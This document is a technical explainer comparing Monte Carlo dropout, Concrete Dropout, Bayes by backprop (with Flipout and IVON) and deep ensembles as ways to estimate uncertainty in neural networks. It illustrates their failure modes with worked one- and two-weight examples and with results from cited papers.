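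A single weight is enough to show the problem. Let the dropout rate be 0.1, the true weight 1 and the input always 1, with no weight decay. The prediction is wz/0.9, where z is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. With noise variance σ², the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2w + \frac{w^2}{0.9}$$

which is lowest at w = 0.9. The passes then return 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so their mean is 0.9 and their variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The number of observations does not appear anywhere in this calculation. More data only bring the fitted weight closer to 0.9. If 100 units all receive the same input and share the work, the variance drops to about 0.0011, but that figure depends on the number of units and, again, not on the amount of data.

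The weight decay in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation is not fixed, because it contains a factor of 1/N, but this changes the spread in the wrong direction. As N grows, the penalty weakens, so the weights grow and the spread increases. In the example, with a normal prior of variance 1 and a noise variance of 1, the dropout variance is 0.09 × (N/(N+1))². It rises from 0.0225 after one observation to 0.074 after ten, while the exact posterior variance, 1/(N+1), falls from 0.5 to 0.091.

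In larger networks, the weights may partly compensate for the dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and the two spreads were almost indistinguishable by the end of training. That experiment used about 200 data points throughout, so it does not show what happens as data accumulate, which was Osband's question.

### Learning the dropout rate

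Gal replies that the dropout rate has to depend on the data. In *Deep Insights*, another chapter of the thesis, he proves for linear regression that the best rate under the variational objective tends to zero as the amount of data grows to infinity, so the approximate posterior collapses to a point, as it should.

Researchers usually choose the dropout rate by grid search, training with several rates and keeping the one with the best validation score. Five candidate rates in each of six layers give 15,625 combinations to train, and an agent that keeps collecting data would have to repeat the search.

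Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, let gradient descent set the rate instead, and they thank Osband for discussions that led to the work. Their method restores a part of the KL term that is constant when the rate is fixed:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2 - K\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

K is the number of input units to a layer that can be dropped. The entropy H(p) is highest at p = 0.5, so the entropy term pulls the dropout rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wider layers. Fitting the data pulls the rate towards 0, more strongly as N grows.

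A gradient also requires a mask that changes smoothly with p, and a mask of zeros and ones does not. Gal and colleagues replace it with a continuous variable, using a random number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a temperature t of 0.1:

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{t}\big[\log p - \log(1-p) + \log u - \log(1-u)\big]\right)$$

The unit's output is multiplied by 1 − z̃. At p = 0.1, drawing u = 0.5 makes z̃ almost 0, so the unit stays on, while drawing u = 0.95 makes z̃ 0.999, so it drops out. Since z̃ exceeds one half only when u is above 0.9, the unit drops out about 10% of the time, as before.

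To test this, they generated points from a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 1 and trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the data grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, the epistemic estimate shrank, and the noise estimate approached 1. Osband had found this behaviour missing. The learned rates are still high, however, for such a simple problem.

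For the single weight, the learned rate p has an exact solution under the same objective. If the observations average 1, then log((1 − p)/p) = N²/(2(N + 1)).

| Observations | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance, rate 0.1 | Learned rate | Dropout variance, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0225 | 0.44 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.074 | 0.011 | 0.0086 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.088 | below 10⁻²¹ | below 10⁻²¹ |

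Learning the dropout rate makes the variance fall, but much too fast. After ten observations the variance is a tenth of the correct value, and after 100 it is almost zero. Wide networks need not behave this way, because their entropy term is larger. Still, the example supports a caveat from Osband and colleagues. They accept that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation, but note that nothing guarantees how fast it converges or how close it is to exact inference.

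Results on standard regression datasets were also mixed. After a final fit of the noise precision, Concrete Dropout's test log-likelihood (higher is better) was about the same as hand-tuned dropout's on Boston housing prices (−2.35 against −2.34), worse on concrete strength (−3.12 against −2.82) and better on building energy use (−0.84 against −1.48).

*Deep Insights* also warns that the variational objective can be a poor guide to choosing the dropout rate. With the noise precision set to 20 or 50, rates that scored better on the objective also did better on test data. With a precision of 10, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective than no dropout, but no dropout had the better test log-likelihood. One of Gal's possible explanations is that the rate is part of the model rather than the approximation, in which case there is no clear justification for using the variational objective to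 optimise it.

### Later objections to the Bayesian reading

Jiri Hron, who had co-written *Concrete Dropout*, and his colleagues argue in *Variational Bayesian dropout: pitfalls and fixes* (2018) that the variational objective is ill-defined. Dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, while a posterior based on a normal prior gives any such set zero probability. The KL divergence between them is therefore infinite and cannot be minimised.

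Gal had encountered this difficulty in his thesis. His derivation replaces each point with a very narrow normal distribution, and the objective diverges as the width goes to zero. As an alternative, he proposed a discrete prior over the numbers that a computer can represent. The KL divergence is then finite, and its derivatives with respect to the weights and the dropout rate are the same as before. This keeps the training procedure justified, but under a slightly different Bayesian model.

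*Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) raises a separate objection to a variant of dropout that multiplies units by Gaussian noise. The justification for this variant relies on a prior that ordinary dropout does not use, and that prior does not generally lead to a valid posterior.

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) tested the approximation on a regression problem with ten weights, whose exact posterior they could compute. Dropout allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings of those weights. None of them was the true one, so the true model had probability zero, and the divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite. The divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2 for various normal approximations.

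That comparison is harsher than it looks, because any finite set of networks, including a deep ensemble, scores infinity on it however good its predictions are. Their other observations are more damaging. The dropout distribution always has many separate peaks, even where the exact posterior has one, and the fitted weights alone determine where those peaks lie. The masks also have the same distribution before and after training. Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore suggest treating the random masks as part of the prior, as an assumption that many weights are zero. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) similarly shows that random noise on the units, combined with a normal prior on the weights, is exactly equivalent to a different prior that shrinks groups of weights together. If the masks are part of the prior, the spread of predictions at test time largely reflects an assumption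 made before seeing any data.

Concrete Dropout only partly resolves this. The data now influence the dropout rate, but all the weights in a layer share one rate, so the masks cannot reflect which of those weights the data determine well and which poorly.

The practical consequences depend on the network. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted a smooth curve to 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle of the data. The intervals from a Gaussian process and from a Bayesian neural network with sampled weights widened in the gap, but the dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. Pooling dropout networks trained from different random starts made the intervals widen in the gap, but this requires several training runs.

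Their dropout networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units. The dropout rate was fixed at 0.15 for every sample size, so the experiment does not test a learned rate. Gal used five layers of 1,024 units on a record of solar irradiance with missing stretches. The dropout spread widened in the gaps, though he judged it considerably too small. For networks with a single hidden layer, both dropout and Bayes by backprop are provably limited in how much uncertainty they can express between clusters of data.

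### Adding a variance head

Kendall and Gal add a variance output to the network, which removes the basic method's assumption that the noise is the same for every input. Each training pass samples a dropout mask, uses it to compute the predicted mean and variance, and minimises the negative log-likelihood. At test time, the average of the predicted variances replaces the constant 1/τ, so the method combines direct variance prediction with dropout's implicit uncertainty estimate.

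*Uncertainty Quality* illustrates the benefit of a variance head with 24 noise-free points from the curve y = x sin x and four very noisy points at the right-hand end. No constant variance suits both groups, but a variance head can raise the variance for the noisy points alone.

The combined model has the weaknesses of the NLL loss, including that badly fitted points lose influence. It can also count some uncertainty twice, because the variance head is trained on the errors of single random passes, which already include the effect of the masks. In the one-weight example with a noise variance of 1, the squared error of a pass averages 1.10, so a variance output that does not depend on the mask settles at 1.10. Adding the spread of 0.09 gives 1.19, but the mean squared error of the averaged prediction of 0.9 is only 1.01.

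### Leaving out the noise, and what the method costs

Without a noise term, the spread of the passes describes uncertainty about the mean, not about the outcome. The code in *What My Deep Model Doesn't Know* (2015), a poster that introduced the method, computes the mean and variance of the outputs of repeated passes without a noise term. In the wind example, omitting the noise gives a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 2.04, and a 90% interval from about 9.3 to 10.7. If the wind really varies around 10 with a variance of 4, only about 26% of outcomes will fall inside that interval.

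For classifiers, the average probability across passes reflects the uncertainty about the label, and the spread supplements it. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which deals with telling real astronomical detections from false ones, computes both and labels the spread as epistemic. The spread alone would be misleading, because if every pass gives a probability of 0.5, the spread is zero even though both labels are equally likely.

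The best argument for Monte Carlo dropout is how little extra work and computation it takes. It needs one training run, adds no parameters, and works on any network that already uses dropout. The code on the poster is a few lines long, and the forward passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani point out that giving every weight its own normal distribution, by contrast, doubles the number of parameters. Tuning does add time, however. On a dataset about ship propulsion, their training took 95 seconds, or 276 seconds including the search for τ, compared with 220 seconds for probabilistic backpropagation, a rival Bayesian method.

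*Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) still justifies Monte Carlo dropout on the grounds that it is easy to use and takes little computation. A grid search over the dropout rate and weight decay gave the highest accuracy at dropout rates between 8% and 18%. The study settled on 12.5%, but choosing the rate for accuracy does not guarantee that the predictions will have the right spread.

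## Bayes by backprop: learning a distribution over the weights

Bayes by backprop gives every weight its own mean and spread and learns both by gradient descent, whereas Monte Carlo dropout has one dropout rate per layer. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) built the method on two earlier ideas. Hinton and van Camp (1993) penalised a network for the amount of information needed to describe its weights, and Graves (2011) used gradient descent to fit an independent normal distribution to each weight. Blundell and colleagues made Graves's gradient estimates unbiased and allowed non-normal priors.

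### The objective and one training step

The approximate posterior q(w) is a "mean-field" distribution, meaning that it treats all the weights as independent. Each weight has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training minimises the same variational objective as in the derivation of dropout, but over this different family of distributions:

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) - E_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big]$$

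The KL term again measures how far the learned distribution is from the prior. If the prior on a weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, that weight adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) to the KL term, which pulls μ towards 0 and σ towards 1.

The average over q has no simple formula for a neural network, so training estimates it from random draws. To let gradients reach μ and σ, the method writes each draw as w = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. It also sets σ = log(1 + e^ρ), the softplus of ρ, to keep σ positive. One training step goes as follows:

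1. Draw a value of ε for every weight and compute w = μ + σε.
2. Run the network with these weights and compute f = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w).
3. Use ordinary backpropagation to find g, the derivative of f with respect to each weight.
4. For μ, take g plus the direct derivative of f with respect to μ. For ρ, take gε/(1 + e^−ρ) plus the direct derivative of f with respect to ρ.
5. Move μ and ρ a small step against these gradients.

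Bayes by backprop evaluates the prior only at the sampled weights, so the KL term does not need a closed-form formula. Blundell and colleagues could therefore use a mixture of a wide and a narrow normal distribution as the prior. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks with 1,200 units per layer had an error of 1.32% with the mixture and 2.04% with a single normal prior. Dropout reached 1.36% and plain training 1.88%. Of the two priors, only the mixture matched dropout, and the test measured accuracy, not calibration.

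Adjusting the prior during training made results worse. A prior has few parameters, so it quickly adapts to the poor starting weights and then holds the network close to them.

### One weight, then two

Take the single weight from the dropout example, with a noise variance of 1, a prior variance of 1 and an input that is always 1. After n observations, the objective is lowest when nσ + σ − 1/σ = 0, which gives

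$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1+n}$$

The exact posterior variance falls from 0.091 after ten observations to 0.001 after a thousand, while the variance with a fixed dropout rate of 0.1 stays near 0.09.

The result is exact because the network has only one weight, so there is no correlation between weights to represent. If the network instead predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both inputs equal 1 in all ten observations, the data determine the sum of the two weights but provide no information about their difference. The weights therefore have a strong negative correlation in the exact posterior, which a mean-field distribution cannot represent.

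| Input | Exact variance of the prediction | Best mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in the training data | 0.095 | 0.182 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2.0 | 0.182 |

The mean-field variance is almost twice too large at the familiar input and eleven times too small at the unfamiliar one.

### Prediction and cost

Each weight needs two numbers, so a network with 2.4 million weights has 4.8 million parameters to train. Prediction works as in Monte Carlo dropout, but each pass uses a fresh draw of the weights instead of a fresh mask. In *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks*, Monemi, Amini and colleagues (2026) describe the original regression method as using a constant noise variance chosen by cross-validation. They instead learn a distribution over that constant, which gives the predictions heavier tails.

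Blundell and colleagues found that each training iteration took about twice as long with Bayes by backprop as with dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg also consider the extra computation at prediction time a significant drawback.

### Why training can be unstable

The single-weight example also shows how noisy the gradients are. Suppose ten observations average 1, and the current values are μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2. If ε = 1, the sampled weight is 0.7 and the gradient for σ is −7.8, so the step increases σ. If ε = −1, the sampled weight is 0.3 and the gradient is +2.2, so the step reduces σ. The correct gradient is −2.8, so the second draw moves σ in the wrong direction.

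Larger batches of training examples do not fully solve this. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, consider a batch of M examples from a training set of N. If Lᵢ is the log-likelihood of example i, the estimated log-likelihood of the whole training set has variance

$$N^2\left(\frac{1}{M}\mathrm{Var}[L_i] + \frac{M-1}{M}\mathrm{Cov}[L_i, L_j]\right)$$

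All examples in the batch share one draw of the weights, so their errors are correlated, and the covariance term does not shrink as M grows. Drawing separate weights for each example would remove this term, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would then need a million random numbers per example.

Local reparameterisation solves this by sampling the input to each unit instead of the weights. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so if the layer below outputs a₁, a₂, …, the sum Σaᵢwᵢ has mean Σaᵢμᵢ and variance Σaᵢ²σᵢ². With outputs of 1 and 2, weight means of 0.5 and 0.3, and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, the sum has mean 1.1 and variance 0.17. The large layer now needs only 1,000 random numbers per example. The exact trick works only for fully connected layers that do not reuse weights, which excludes the convolutional layers common in image networks.

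Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, remove most of the correlation in convolutional and recurrent networks too. They draw one matrix of weight noise, ΔW, for the whole batch, then flip its signs differently for each example n:

$$\Delta W_n = \Delta W \circ r_n s_n^{\top}$$

The vectors rₙ and sₙ contain random values of +1 and −1, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. Noise that is independent and symmetric around zero has the same distribution after the flips, so the gradient stays unbiased. For a batch of size M, the variance of the gradient is

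$$\text{shared noise: } \frac{\alpha}{M}+\frac{M-1}{M}(\beta+\gamma), \qquad \text{Flipout: } \frac{\alpha}{M}+\frac{M-1}{M}\gamma$$

Here α is the variance for a single example, β is the covariance that the sign flips remove, and γ is the covariance that remains. If α is 100, β is 1 and γ is negligible, a batch of 10,000 has a gradient variance of 1.01 with shared noise and 0.01 with Flipout. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, γ was small enough that Flipout did as well as fully independent noise. Flipout takes about twice as much computation per update as shared noise.

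In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) call Bayes by backprop computationally intensive and unstable, so they use Flipout. Even with Flipout, they trained for 300 passes through the data on a small two-class problem, compared with 100 for dropout and ensembles.

The starting spreads also matter. If a unit receives 1,000 inputs of size 1 and every weight starts with a spread of 0.1, the noise in the unit's input has a variance of 10, which can obscure the signal. A starting spread of 0.01 reduces that variance to 0.1.

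The weight on the KL term can also cause trouble. When training uses batches, each batch's loss should include only a share of this term, because including all of it counts the prior once per batch. In the one-weight example, multiplying the KL term by κ changes the fitted variance to κ/(n + κ). With 1,000 observations, the variance is 0.001 at κ = 1, but 0.0099 if each of ten batches includes the full term (κ = 10). Blundell and colleagues found it useful to divide the term unevenly, with about half on the first batch of each pass, a quarter on the second, and so on.

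Some researchers deliberately set κ below 1 because this improves predictions, a finding known as the cold posterior effect. At κ = 0.1, the variance in the example falls to 0.0001. The spread then no longer matches the stated Bayesian model, so the method loses its original justification even if accuracy improves.

### Between separated clusters of data

A network trained on wind farm measurements from calm days and storms, but none in between, should make less certain predictions for moderate winds. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that some networks cannot represent this increase in uncertainty, regardless of the prior or how well they are trained.

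Their theorem for mean-field distributions covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Take a point r on the line between two inputs p and q. If the line passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than p and q are, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

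The same bound holds if the line is perpendicular to the plane where one input variable is zero and crosses it, and r is closer to that plane than p and q are. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both p and q, it can be at most 0.14 at r. Foong and colleagues also checked lines between random points, which the theorem does not cover, and saw similar behaviour.

For Monte Carlo dropout on the same architecture, with no dropout on the inputs, the variance is provably a convex function of the input. On the line segment between any two inputs, it therefore cannot exceed the larger of its values at those inputs. In the example, the standard deviation in the gap is at most 0.1.

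Under dropout, the weights from the hidden units to the output are independent, so the variance of the output is the sum, over hidden units, of each weight's variance times the square of the unit's output. The square of a ReLU output is convex, so the variance is convex too. Correlated weights could add negative terms and let the variance rise in the middle. The exact posterior does give wider intervals in the gap, so the narrow intervals come from the approximation, not the model.

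The theoretical limit does not apply to networks with two hidden layers. With enough units, both mean-field distributions and dropout without input dropout can match any continuous mean and variance functions on a bounded region as closely as desired. For mean-field distributions, the construction uses two units in the second hidden layer. One outputs the desired mean, and the other outputs the desired standard deviation and has an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

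Training may still not find such a solution, even when one exists. Foong and colleagues started deeper networks from weight distributions that already gave wide intervals in the gap, and minimising the variational objective removed them. Depth can still help. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a thesis on these approximations, a three-layer mean-field network showed substantial uncertainty in the gap, though less than a near-exact method did.

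The problem has practical consequences when a network chooses its own training data. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled points from a dataset on ship propulsion and added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the highest predicted variance. For a mean-field network with one hidden layer, this gave a test error of 0.94, compared with 0.15 for points chosen at random. With four hidden layers, the two strategies were about equal (0.31 and 0.32). With exact inference in the infinitely wide version of the one-layer network, choosing by variance reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.04. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the standard splits of ordinary benchmarks into training and test data do not adequately test predictions in gaps, so these benchmarks can miss such failures.

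### Wide networks that ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove that for networks of any depth, the predictions of the best mean-field distribution converge to those of the prior as the width tends to infinity, apart from a possible constant shift. The exact posterior still fits the data. The proof assumes a fixed dataset, normal noise with constant variance, standard normal priors on the weights, and layers scaled so that their outputs stay bounded as the width grows. The activation function must also have a limited slope and be odd, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z), as with tanh.

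The reason is that the data justify only a limited move away from the prior. The prior itself is one possible choice of q, with a KL term of zero, and the best q must do at least as well. This caps its KL term at a value that does not depend on the width. With one hidden layer of M units and D inputs, the average prediction can differ from the prior's by at most

$$\frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1+\lVert x\rVert^2/D}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

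If the KL term is 10 and the inputs have a typical size of 1, the limit is 0.30 for 1,000 units and 0.03 for 100,000 units. In an experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, the average prediction of networks wider than 1,000 units was within about 0.01 of the prior's.

The general bounds are too loose to apply to most networks in use. Ignoring constants, they require the width to be much larger than N^(L+1), where N is the number of observations and L the number of hidden layers. For 1,000 observations, the width must be far more than a million units with one hidden layer, or a billion with two. It is unclear whether deeper networks resist the effect or whether the proof is just less precise for them.

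ReLU is not odd, and Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which very wide ReLU networks do learn. But in their experiments, wider networks fitted the data worse with both ReLU and tanh. They suggest that reducing the weight on the KL term may help in practice by counteracting this excessive pull towards the prior. Klein (2025) also reports in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* that the activation function strongly affects convergence, accuracy and uncertainty in variational training.

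### Variational training at scale

For several years, these results and poor performance on large networks led many researchers to doubt that variational training could work at scale. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, challenge that view with an optimiser called IVON. It keeps the independent normal distributions of Bayes by backprop but does not train the spreads by ordinary gradient descent. Instead, it estimates the curvature h of the average loss for each weight and sets

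$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}}$$

where δ is the weight decay and λ is normally the number of training examples. A weight gets a small spread if changing it would quickly raise the loss. In the one-weight example, h = 1, λ = n and δ = 1/n, which again gives a variance of 1/(n + 1). The starting value of h still needs care, since too small a value makes the initial spreads large and can destabilise training.

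IVON takes almost the same amount of computation per step as AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a 773-million-parameter GPT-2 language model from scratch and reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) of 12.6, against 13.0 with AdamW. On ImageNet, an image network trained with IVON reached 77.5% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.022, compared with 75.2% and 0.066 for AdamW. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent came closer to IVON, at 76.6% and 0.038.

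IVON could be compared with Bayes by backprop only on a smaller problem, CIFAR-10, because Bayes by backprop, the older method, is hard to apply to larger ones.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
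| Deep ensemble of five networks | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |

Bayes by backprop did no better than ordinary training. Since IVON uses the same family of distributions, much of that poor result probably comes from the optimisation rather than the independence assumption. The theorem of Foong and colleagues still applies to IVON in networks with one hidden layer, because it depends only on the family. IVON also works poorly with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations within each batch.

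Later work uses IVON mainly to adapt existing models. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applies it to LoRA, which fine-tunes a language model by training small added matrices, and reports better accuracy and calibration than AdamW and two other Bayesian methods. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) extends it to models that answer questions about images and can decline to answer. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), the setting λ controls how much a language model explores during reinforcement learning, and a weight distribution whose spread is tuned for exploration may not match the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

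Other researchers are changing the family of distributions. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin random matrices, which makes the weights correlated and reduces the number of parameters. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a mean-field distribution needs two million parameters, while thin matrices of width 10 need on the order of 20,000.

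### What a spread for every weight makes possible

Bayes by backprop can generate any number of different networks from one training run with twice the usual number of parameters, whereas an ensemble of five needs five runs and five sets of weights. The spread of each weight's distribution also helps to show which weights can be removed. Blundell and colleagues ranked the weights of an MNIST network by |μ|/σ, the size of the mean relative to the spread, and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. Removing 95% of the weights raised the error only from 1.24% to 1.29%.

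"Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" also tested whether the uncertainty was useful for making decisions. In a simulated task, an agent chose whether to eat mushrooms. It gained 5 points for each edible one, and for each poisonous one it had an equal chance of losing 35 points or gaining 5. Declining to eat scored zero. An agent that always took the action with the highest predicted reward ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps. The Bayes by backprop agent drew new weights for each decision, so its choices varied most while the weights were uncertain. It tried mushrooms from the start and soon made almost no mistakes.

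## Deep ensembles: why separately trained networks disagree

Each network in a deep ensemble comes from a separate training run, unlike in Bayes by backprop. Researchers had long combined networks to improve accuracy before Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed doing so to estimate uncertainty.

### Five networks and an equal mixture

For regression, their method works as follows:

1. Give each network a mean output and a variance head, and use the NLL as the loss.
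2. Start M networks from different random weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each one separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples in a different order for each network.
4. Combine the predictions as a mixture in which every network has the same weight:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{N}\big(y;\ \mu_m(x), \sigma_m^2(x)\big)$$

Adversarial training, an optional step, adds a copy of each example with its inputs shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It did not help significantly on the regression benchmarks.

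Older ensemble methods often use bootstrapping, which trains each member on a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their results worse.

An ensemble needs variance heads because the spread between its networks can greatly understate the uncertainty. On a dataset of songs and their release years, five networks trained on squared error, with uncertainty estimated only from their spread, gave 80% intervals that contained just 20% of outcomes. On Boston housing prices, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 17.28 for five such networks and 10.61 for ten. It was 2.55 for a single network with a variance head and 2.41 for five of these, so most of the improvement came from the variance head.

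Some studies still use the spread alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trains ten networks without variance heads and reports a band of two standard deviations across their predictions. Omitting the variance heads is easier to defend when the targets are simulation outputs, which have no measurement noise.

### What averaging can and cannot repair

Every member trains on the NLL, so each can develop the problems of that loss, including a collapsed variance and a poorly fitted mean. Averaging helps if only some members fail. Suppose five networks predict a mean of 0 and the outcome is 1. Four have a variance of 1, and the fifth has a collapsed variance of 0.01. The fifth network alone has an NLL of 48.6, but the mixture has an NLL of 1.64, close to the 1.42 of a good member. If all five variances had collapsed to 0.01, the mixture would also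 have an NLL of 48.6.

The NLL of the mixture is never higher than the average NLL of its members, because the negative logarithm is a convex function. This is not guaranteed for the single normal distribution that often replaces the mixture.

Averaging also leaves the errors that the members share. Let the error in each predicted mean have variance v, and let the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Then

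$$\text{error variance of the average} = v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right), \qquad \text{expected spread} = v(1-\rho)\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

With v = 1, M = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the average has an error variance of 0.6 and the spread is 0.4. Raising ρ to 0.9 increases the error variance to 0.92 but reduces the spread to 0.08, so the members agree more closely even though their average is less accurate.

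Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' results for building energy use show a shared weakness of this kind. The typical error of the predicted mean was 2.11 for a single network trained with the variance loss and 2.09 for an ensemble of five, but 1.61 for an ensemble of five trained on squared error. On the yacht data, however, the ensemble trained with the variance loss had the lower error, 1.58 compared with 2.78.

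### Where the disagreement comes from

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can make different predictions because the loss has many low points. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) tested whether different random starts lead to different functions or just to different weights. Two networks can have different weights but make the same predictions, for example if the only difference is that two hidden units have been swapped along with their connections.

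Researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and counted how often two networks predicted different labels. Networks saved at different points in one run mostly agreed, while networks trained from different initial weights disagreed much more. They also sampled weights around a finished network, using dropout, random directions and normal distributions. The sampled networks could be far from the original in weight space but still made similar predictions.

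Separately trained networks also disagreed much more on unfamiliar images. On photographs of house numbers, a measure of the difference between the classifiers' predicted probabilities was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.155 for samples in random directions and 0.034 for samples with independent normal noise on each weight.

This helps explain why ensembles can express uncertainty that sampling around one solution misses. But the experiments cover only classification. They also do not test Bayes by backprop directly, because their normal distributions came from the last steps of ordinary training runs, while Bayes by backprop learns the spread of its weight distributions during training.

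Fort and colleagues separated the effects of the starting weights and the order of the training examples on disagreement between networks. Both contributed, but the starting weights mattered more. The order had a larger effect at high learning rates than at low ones. On graphics processors, even two runs with the same starting weights and order gave slightly different predictions.

### A linear model with two weights

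A small linear model shows which kinds of uncertainty these differences can measure. Suppose the prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and every training input is (1, 0), so the data provide information about w₁ but none about w₂. Each member starts with both weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and gradient descent minimises the squared error.

In every member, w₁ moves to the average of the labels. The gradient for w₂ is always zero, so w₂ keeps its random starting value. The members therefore agree exactly at (1, 0), and their predictions at (0, 1) have a variance of 1.

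The second result is correct if the starting distribution is also the prior, but the first is wrong because an average of noisy labels does not determine w₁ exactly. With n observations and noise variance σ², the exact posterior variance of w₁ is σ²/(n + σ²), yet the ensemble members' estimates of w₁ don't differ at all, however noisy the labels are. All the members see the same labels, so their estimates all have the same error.

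The table compares several ways of training the members, with ten observations and a noise variance of 4.

| Training of the members | Variance at (1, 0) | Variance at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, for comparison | 0.286 | 1 |
| Different starts only | 0 | 1 |
| Different starts, with weight decay towards zero | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty towards a separate random draw for each member | 0.082 | 1 |
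| The same penalty, plus fresh noise on the labels | 0.286 | 1 |

Variance heads would estimate the noise variance of 4, but not the additional 0.286. Omitting it hardly affects a prediction of the next outcome but could mislead someone deciding whether to collect more data. Bootstrapping would restore some of the missing variance, about 0.36 on average in this case, but each member would train on fewer distinct examples.

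With enough training, ordinary weight decay pulls w₂ to zero in every member, so they all make the same prediction at (0, 1), even though that input is unlike any in the data.

### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue that it approximates Bayesian prediction effectively. They reason that the goal is to compute the average prediction over the posterior, not to draw samples that represent the posterior itself. A second network that fits the data well but makes the same predictions as the first adds little to that average, so a few different solutions can be more useful than many samples around one.

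They tested this on a small regression problem, using 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, as the reference. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to the reference than a mean-field distribution did, especially between clusters of data, where the mean-field intervals were much too narrow. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer, while drawing more samples from the mean-field distribution made almost no difference. However, ensembles usually have about five networks, and even the ensemble of 50 was only an approximation.

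Another objection is that Bayesian averaging differs from combining models. Bayesian averaging assumes that one model is right and spreads probability over several only because the data have not yet identified it, whereas other ensembles combine models to represent something that no single model can. Wilson and Izmailov reply that deep ensembles retrain the same architecture, so their members should converge on one explanation as data accumulate, as a posterior does. But the linear example shows that the members can agree before the data justify it.

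Osband and colleagues prove that in a linear model with normal noise, two changes to the training make an ensemble member an exact sample from the posterior. The first adds fresh noise to every label, with the same variance as the real noise. The second penalises the distance between the weights and a random draw from the prior. These changes produce the last row of the table.

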